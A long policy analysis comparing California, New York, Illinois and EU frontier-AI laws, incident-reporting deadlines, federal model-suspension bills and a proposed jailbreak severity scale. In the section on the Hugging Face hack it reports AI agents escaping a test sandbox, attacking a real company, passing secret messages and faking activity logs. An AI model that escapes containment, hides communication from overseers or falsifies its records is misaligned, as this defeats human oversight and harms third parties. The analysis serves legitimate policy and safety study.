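The pact that six AI developers signed in September 2026 carries no penalties, but three US states and the EU have passed laws that do. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and the EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. A large developer usually sells in all four places, and it can obey all four sets of rules at once. The three state laws are nearly the same. The stability of the rules is more doubtful, because politicians have already rewritten New York's law, moved some of the EU's deadlines and proposed a much stricter regime in California.

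### What a developer can know in advance

All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Much of the Californian statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), matches the amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, almost word for word.

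Developers can tell early whether these duties apply to them, because they choose how much computing power to use before training starts, and a company that first earns $500 million in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028. The test is easy to apply but only loosely related to danger, since a smaller model may be better at hacking than a bigger one. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and, when it does, to consider how early a developer could tell that the law covered it.

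The EU's threshold is lower. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
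| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a risk summary for each new model | Same | Same, plus information from audits | A summary of training data and, under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk |
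| First report of an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Reportedly 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Reportedly $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
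| Power to stop a release | None | None on safety grounds | None | The Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's 72-hour deadline and $3 million fine are less certain, because Tech Jacks Solutions reported them before the governor signed the law and warned readers to check them against the bill.

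The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are complying with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties but must find another way to prove it has met them, so signing makes a company's position more predictable.

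New York comes closest to requiring permission. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's ownership and points of contact. The regulator cannot use it to reject a model as too dangerous.

The state laws can still restrict a release indirectly, because a large developer must follow its own published framework. If that framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model without certain safeguards, such a release breaks the law. But the fine alone will not deter a developer that expects to earn $10 million a day from a launch, because it would earn back California's maximum fine for one violation in less than two and a half hours. It may care more about a court ruling that it broke its published commitments.

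California and New York require smaller frontier developers to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the main penalty clauses in both laws mention only large developers. A smaller developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, therefore has little idea what would happen if it didn't comply.

### One attack and its deadlines

To see how the deadlines fit together, suppose the developer of the invented model Kestrel, which is good at hacking, earns $2 billion a year, sells in all four places and has signed the EU's Code. A customer leaves a Kestrel agent to work unsupervised, and the agent attacks a company whose software runs hospitals in California, New York, Illinois and France. The attack destroys $1.2 billion of property and puts patients in danger. The developer learns all of this at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027.

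| Deadline | Who must hear from the developer | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2 | A suitable authority, such as the police | California and New York allow 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Wednesday, March 3 | The EU's AI Office | The Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday, March 4 | New York's Department of Financial Services and, reportedly, Illinois's emergency management agency | 72 hours |
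| Tuesday, March 16 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| Wednesday, March 31 | The AI Office again | An update every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | The AI Office again | A final report |

One document could meet most of the incident-reporting requirements in California, New York and the EU. The two states require the same four things: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The EU requires much more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and any corrective action. A developer that writes the EU report first can satisfy the two states by adding a paragraph or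 two.

California and New York may also accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, although New York would still ask for a copy. That option is of little use for now because the US has no comprehensive federal AI law.

The requirements would differ if the attack had destroyed only $600 million of property and hurt nobody. The developer would still have to report it to the AI Office within two days. It probably wouldn't have to report it to the states, because they define catastrophic harm as at least $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If accountants raised the estimate above $1 billion in April, the state deadlines would start then, weeks after the attack.

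The same gap exists for stolen model weights. Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. California and New York require a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, and by then copies could have spread widely.

### The hack that California did not need to hear about

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards for the test, and the models escaped from the test environment to find the answers. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

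Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. All three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, and three of its four categories require serious harm that has already happened. The fourth applies if all of these are true:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
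- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The way it did so showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

KQED reads the second condition as excluding the hack because OpenAI was running a safety evaluation. That reading seems too broad. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking but, as Arnold and Llerena point out, not to make the models deceive the company or attack a real business. They find the third condition the hardest to meet, since the hack caused limited losses and did not come close to causing mass injury.

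A California Office of Emergency Services official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" that would have required OpenAI to report it, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings are much better evidence of deception than the public had in July, but they do not establish whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

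Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it. A reporting rule should start that investigation, so it makes little sense to require its findings first. The definition is also less predictable than the deadlines, because two careful lawyers could disagree about whether an incident meets it, and therefore about whether the 72 hours have begun.

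The EU's rules were not much clearer. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a separate case in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but nobody has explained which duty it was meeting, since the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The Act's incident duties apply only once a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack. However, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale in Europe.

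When it is unclear whether an incident must be reported, filing a report is probably the safer choice in the EU. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, although it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November, claiming that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack. The reporting threshold did not determine whether OpenAI would be sued, and SB 53 leaves developers' other legal duties in place. The state may therefore sue a company over an incident it did not have to report.

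### SB 53's first year

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and the state is supposed to check their claims. The law is meant to produce information that legislators can use to write better rules later.

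*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls California's law "a critical first step" but identifies basic choices the state still faces, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. A year after the law passed, a developer could therefore know that it had to publish a framework without knowing how much detail would satisfy the state. One of the report's writers now works at the office that receives the incident reports and another works at Anthropic, which gives the report some inside knowledge but also some possible bias.

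There is little public evidence about how SB 53 is working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

That doubt follows from the law's design. Singer and colleagues say that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) counters that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law's text supports the critics. It punishes false statements and protects employees who report danger, but it neither lets officials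 inspect companies nor requires audits.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the lighter approach because disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and lets the state build rules around risks that have appeared. But the state can only build such rules if it hears about those risks. In the clearest case so far, the public learned what happened from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators OpenAI chose to let in. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

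Illinois tries to fill this gap with yearly audits, which check whether a developer follows its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass, but the audit would still help outsiders predict what the developer will do. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to US securities law, which requires companies to disclose the facts and leaves investors to judge them.

### Laws that change before they settle

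New York amended its law before anyone had to comply with it. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. They finished in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original maximum fines were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final version cut these by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment also defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

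A company that began preparing in June 2025 would have wasted some of its work. But the final text was available nine months before the law took effect, and it was closer to California's law than the first version was. The revision made New York's law less stable in the short term but made the two states' rules more coherent.

New York's requirements may change again, because the state's regulator can write rules to implement the Act and consider extra reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. This could help developers if the regulator uses the power to clarify vague terms, such as "deception" by a model. California's emergency office has no comparable general power under SB 53.

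California is considering much bigger changes. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On November 18, the state published recommendations that go far beyond disclosure. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

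If the legislature adopts these proposals, a state that could not block any release in 2026 will be able to switch a model off. Developers have notice, because the state published the proposals and legislators would have to debate and pass them. The federal order against Fable 5 gave Anthropic only hours of notice. A law that changes every year is harder to plan around, but when the process is open, companies can see the changes coming and argue about them.

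### Europe's postponed deadlines

The EU's largest change to the AI Act's timetable was to delay the duties for "high-risk systems", which are AI products for sensitive uses. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the start date for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and education from August 2026 to December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028.

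The main argument for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The Act sets general requirements, for example that a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn these into detailed specifications. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without the standards, companies would have had a firm deadline but only a rough idea of how to meet it. The FDA's experience with medical devices suggests that this kind of gap is harmful.

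The argument against the delay is that it penalised companies that had taken the original date seriously. If a firm spent €2 million to be ready by August 2026 and money costs it 10% a year, spending 16 months early cost it about €270,000. That is bearable if the work is still useful in December 2027, but the loss is much greater if the final standards differ from what the firm built and it has to start again. A rival that did nothing avoided both losses, and both firms have now learned that waiting can save money.

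Companies probably found it hardest to plan while lawmakers were debating the delay. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, but August 2026 remained the legal deadline until lawmakers agreed, so a cautious company had to keep spending on work that it might not need for another year. The Commission had also wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan around but could again arrive before the standards are ready.

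The delay probably made the content of the high-risk rules more predictable but the EU's deadlines less believable. It will look like a sensible correction if the standards arrive and the new dates hold. A second postponement would again make companies look unwise for preparing early.

None of this delayed the duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on schedule in August 2026, and developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply. The delay affects a bank that uses a frontier model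 to score loan applications far more than it affects the company that built the model.

### Should federal law override the states?

The Trump administration wants to preempt state AI laws, arguing that companies serving a national market can't work with 50 different sets of rules. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it, as CSIS recounts. The administration's AI Action Plan then recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. An executive order alone cannot override a valid state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do that.

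The complaint has some merit for AI laws in general. States have introduced hundreds of bills on subjects from chatbots to hiring, and a start-up with customers across the country may struggle to track them. The complaint has much less merit for frontier laws. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and says they have effectively created a national standard. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) likewise finds that the Illinois law largely follows the other two. These firms advise the companies that must comply, so they have little reason to understate the burden.

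The remaining differences cost money, but the companies that bear most of the cost can afford it. If duplicate filings and different deadlines cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The Illinois audit may cost more, but it is an additional duty that a developer can meet without breaking any other state's law.

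Opponents of the state laws have a better argument about future laws than about current ones, because legislatures don't have to keep copying one another. If California sets its own safety standards and New York later sets different ones, a model could pass in one state and fail in the other. Frontier AI bills are also under discussion in Michigan and Massachusetts, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told officials to study independent verification of AI. Concerns about a patchwork seem exaggerated under the laws of December 2026, but that could change by 2028.

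Harmonized laws can also share the same flaws. All three states copied the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face hack exposed the same gap in each law. If one state had tried a broader definition, the others could have learned from the results. This is part of CSIS's case for treating the states as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law.

The strongest objection to preemption is that Congress could override the state laws before replacing them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and without the state laws, no US law specific to frontier AI would require developers to publish a framework or report a catastrophe. The voluntary federal review and the September pact would remain, but neither has published rules with penalties.

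European duties would also remain. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with non-EU countries under agreements with them. The US government might have to rely on such an agreement to learn about an accident at a company in San Francisco.

Preemption that left this gap would not give developers predictable rules. Few of them would expect the gap to last, and after the events of June 2026 they would have good reason to fear that officials would fill it by improvising after the next alarming report. A federal law that replaced the state duties with equivalent ones could instead give developers a single form, one deadline and one regulator to ask when a definition was unclear. ARI opposes using SB 53 as that federal standard because the law lacks verification. That objection is about how strong the rule should be, which Congress would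 have to decide whether or not it preempted state law.

The dispute may already be affecting preparation for the Illinois audits, which begin in January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. That is good advice if the requirement survives, but a developer that expects Congress to remove it has a reason to wait. So do auditors, who would have to hire and train specialists for a market that a federal law could abolish. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that this market is not yet large enough. If too few auditing firms are ready when the requirement takes effect, the threat of preemption will have weakened the audits even if Congress never passes a law.

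## What would a predictable process for approving or recalling a model contain?

None of the three state laws lets officials block a release on safety grounds, and in June 2026 the federal government used export law to stop a release. Members of Congress, developers and advocacy groups have since proposed procedures to replace such ad hoc action. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require developers to get approval before a release.

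### Before a release

A developer first has to know whether the process applies to its model. If the test is secret, as in the current federal review, the developer can find out only by asking. The FRONTIER Act uses figures that a company's own engineers and accountants can check. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the developer's size. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past 36 months and taken in more than $50 million. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion. The state laws set a higher revenue threshold of $500 million in a single year. A start-up that spent $2 billion and took in $100 million over three years would count as large under the Act but not under the state laws. A start-up with almost no revenue would not count as large under either.

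*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Small developers would therefore know that no official could suddenly bring them under the law. But if a company learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, instead proposes that the regulator review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities.

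The developer then needs to know what evidence to bring. Makers of medical devices got faster decisions once the FDA told them what evidence it needed. A release process for models could likewise publish the abilities it tests, the score thresholds and the safeguards it requires above them. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this by giving the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, after public comment. For very large developers, however, federally licensed private auditors, which the Act calls independent verification organisations, would judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Act's test is whether the safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which nobody knows how to calculate for a frontier model.

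Each auditor would also propose its own benchmarks and methods for Commerce to approve. Two developers with identical models could then face different tests, and either could pick the auditor it expected to be lenient. ARI's plan allows less of this, because the government would set one minimum standard and developers would have to state their thresholds as test results or observable behaviour.

The process also has to specify who makes the final decision. A developer that hears from the White House, the Treasury, the NSA and Commerce in one week cannot tell whose agreement is enough. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Secretary the final say over emergency orders. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. Developers would therefore know whom to persuade, but that person would be a politician who could overrule the technical staff. A competing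 bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

A time limit stops officials from blocking a model by never answering. The rule for what happens when time runs out matters more than the number of days. A blueprint OpenAI published in June would require CAISI to test models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that CAISI could not block a release and that developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default, or ban them by default if developers had to wait for its answer.

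Some of the richest companies in the world would have much more reason to lobby for funding for more testers if the agency's silence meant refusal than if it meant approval. One compromise would be a 30-day limit with one 30-day extension, available only if the testers can describe in writing the problem they are still investigating. Reviewers would be under less pressure to rush a hard case, and the developer could plan for a wait of at most 60 days.

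### After something goes wrong

An official who can only ban a model or leave it alone will overreact to some problems and ignore others. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular users, uses or ways of accessing the model, or allow it only with specified safeguards. The Secretary would not have to start with the mildest effective remedy, but would have to lift any part of an order that proved unnecessary.

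Written reasons help a developer see what to fix, which Anthropic could not work out from the June letter. Under the Act, the Secretary would have to state in each order the danger, the conditions for ending the order and any repair that would be enough. Once the developer met those conditions, the Secretary would have to withdraw the order. Other developers might learn little from the most urgent cases, though, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress would get a copy of either within three days.

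Emergency orders also need an end date. Without one, a developer can get its model back only by proving that it is safe, and officials can keep an old order in force by doing nothing. A provisional order under the Act would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary would have to find that the danger still existed.

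The Act is weakest on appeals. A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and prove that the evidence supported it, but could also choose the hearing officer. No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore shut down a model for six weeks, then withdraw the order or let it lapse, without ever having to show a judge that the model was dangerous.

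ARI proposes that an emergency order take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

Drafters most easily forget to require equal treatment of similar models. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders does not require the Secretary to check whether other companies' models share the weakness that prompted an order. Congress could add a duty to run the same test on every public model of similar ability within a week, and to act on the results or explain why not. Courts would help a little, since they can strike down a final order as "arbitrary" if officials treat similar cases differently without a good reason.

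### A scale for jailbreaks

Officials can match the remedy to the problem only if they can tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which rates jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other public tools can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
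| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It finds a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

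The four scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Assessors may raise the final level, for instance because the flaw will take a long time to fix, but may not lower it.

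Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated well above zero. A jailbreak that led a model to the same flaw today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

The Amazon report of June 2026 would also be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do everything in it, because the capability gain would be zero and the scoring would stop there.

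If an independent tester disagreed and gave the report some points for capability gain, breadth would probably add a little, since the technique exposed several vulnerabilities. Discoverability would add little or nothing if Amazon kept the method confidential. The score for ease of weaponization would depend on how much skilled prompting the researchers needed. The result therefore depends mostly on a comparison that Anthropic ran itself.

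The scale also measures only what testers have got out of a model, which may be less than the same technique could get. If Amazon's researchers tried only modest tasks, a zero would mean that nobody had yet shown anything dangerous. A careful scorer would try the technique on harder tasks before assigning CJS-0. Because the scale compares each model to the others, a jailbreak that got a model to write a devastating attack would score zero if five other public models could already write one, even though the public would be in more danger than if no model could. The scale can rank flaws by urgency, but it can't be used to judge whether models in general have become too dangerous.

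Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. These companies build frontier models or sell access to them, so they all benefit if most jailbreaks count as minor. Anthropic had a further interest, because the scale gives the lowest rating to the jailbreak that had just cost it 18 days of sales. The criteria are still sensible, and the partners include the company whose report led to the ban. The greater risk is that a developer will apply the scale to its own model.

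Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. An international association of incident-response teams maintains that system, so no single software company controls it. CAISI could maintain a similar system for jailbreaks and have independent testers assign the scores.

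A rating still doesn't tell officials what to do. Anthropic has promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but a public process would need a response for each level. It might look like this:

| Level | Possible response |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Record the flaw and fix it in the next routine update |
| CJS-1 | Fix it within 30 days |
| CJS-2 | Fix it within a week, and block the affected kind of request until then |
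| CJS-3 | Limit the affected abilities to verified organisations until independent testers confirm the repair |
| CJS-4 | Suspend the model at once under an emergency order |

### The June case under a full process

Suppose all these parts had existed on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive told officials about the jailbreak. The officials would have sent the call to CAISI, which would have asked Amazon for the written report and passed it to Anthropic that evening. On Friday, CAISI would have run the technique on Fable 5 and given the same tasks to other public models. Three outcomes were possible:

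- **The other models do just as well.** The jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic repairs it, and no customer loses access.
- **Fable 5 writes an attack that no other public model can.** The jailbreak might be CJS-3. Anthropic has to limit Fable 5's hacking abilities to verified organisations, but students and accountants can still use the model. Mythos 5 stays available to its partners, since a way around Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to cut off people whom Anthropic had trusted with fewer of them.
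- **The testers cannot tell by Friday night.** Officials suspend Fable 5 and explain in writing which test result would end the suspension.

The third outcome is closest to the situation officials described. Even then, the shutdown would probably have been much shorter. The main unanswered question was whether other models could do the same things, and testers should be able to settle that in days. Fable 5 might have been back by the middle of the following week.

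The FRONTIER Act on its own would have changed less, and its main benefit would have been a written explanation. A provisional order issued on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, long enough to cover the entire shutdown without court review. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on June 13, the Secretary could have waited until July 13 to decide. A request to lift the order would have required an answer by June 27.

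That explanation might have been hard to write. The Act sets about the same threshold for a catastrophe as the state laws, and the risk of one must be foreseeable and material. A cyber weapon risk counts only if the model provides help that "is not publicly available". If the free Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could give the same help, the Secretary would have needed more evidence than Amazon's report.

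Under ARI's plan, the order would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, June 15, unless the government had gone to court. Officials would have spent the weekend deciding whether they could convince a judge.

A formal notice would also have left a record of who did what. A senior official in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's unwillingness to address the government's concerns, but people close to Anthropic deny that it refused. The FRONTIER Act would normally require the Secretary to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing.

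Officials might still have been able to avoid the new procedure. The Act would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick justified the June letter by citing the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the Act did not apply. A judge would then have to decide whether that was the real reason, and public remarks about a "cyber weapon" would help the developer's case.

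### The main proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

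Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe.

Anthropic was also circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published, The Next Web reported in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws.

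| Proposal | Check before release | Power to stop a model | Other main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Published framework and yearly audit, plus licensed private auditors for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | Introduced in the House in July |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private auditors | No required decision on whether to block a release | Overrides state laws for three years | June draft, which led to the FRONTIER Act |
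| Senate draft | Negotiators disagree about who should test | Government, for certain models it judges unsafe | Developers can challenge a block in federal court | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Mandatory CAISI test | CAISI cannot block a release | Developers may release if CAISI misses its deadline | Company proposal from June |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators need no licence | Government, after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Overrides some state laws | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes |
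| ARI's plan | Government examiners check each developer against federal standards | Senior officials in named offices, in an emergency | Orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court; the whole law expires after nine years | Advocacy proposal |
| Third Way's plan | Mandatory review of every new frontier model | The reviewer, if the model fails | Blocks are temporary and reversible where possible | Advocacy proposal from August |

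None of these had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no progress since the House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none had reached a vote of the full House. In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety.

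### Permission first or proof first

The main disagreement is over who must act when nobody is sure a model is safe. Third Way's plan requires the developer to wait until a reviewer clears the model, while Anthropic's draft lets the developer release it unless the government can prove an imminent catastrophe. Sexton, who wrote Third Way's plan, complains that neither House proposal requires anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it.

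Approval does the most good before release, because nobody has the model yet. It also shows customers that someone other than the seller has checked the product. But every safe model has to wait for approval too. Sexton acknowledges that agencies can be very slow, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. Companies that want to keep out competitors, or a White House that wants to punish a company, would also have reason to seek control of a reviewer with a veto.

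If the government must prove that a model is dangerous before blocking its release, developers can be confident of being able to release almost any model. But most of the evidence of misuse appears after release. If the model's weights have been published, even proof found a week later comes too late, because the copies people have downloaded can't be recalled.

The choice depends partly on how often dangerous models appear and how much damage they would do, as some invented figures show. Suppose developers release 40 frontier models a year, a review delays each by a month, and each delay costs $30 million. Reviews then cost $1.2 billion a year. Suppose reviewers would catch 80% of dangerous models, while officials who had to prove their case would stop only 30% in time. If two of the 40 models are dangerous, reviews prevent one more disaster a year, so they are worth the cost if a disaster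 does more than $1.2 billion of damage. If only one dangerous model appears every ten years, a disaster would have to do more than $24 billion of damage to justify the reviews.

People who think dangerous models are common will therefore favour requiring approval before release, while people who think such models are rare will favour requiring proof of danger. Testing every model would help show who is right, which is a good argument for mandatory tests even if Congress gives nobody the power to refuse a release.

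The FRONTIER Act sets a looser standard than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the catastrophe does not have to be close. Under that reading, a Secretary could suspend a model because of a bad test result, either on the day of its release or during its development. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, and until one ruled, developers would not know how much evidence the government needed.

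The Foundation for American Innovation attacked the June executive order as involuntary licensing, but it views the Act favourably in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. So some critics of ad hoc control may accept a power to stop models if the law limits it. A law could go further by requiring a test for every covered model and letting officials hold back only those that cross a published threshold. Most developers would lose little time, and the government would not have to wait for signs of an attack.

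### What the Constitution allows

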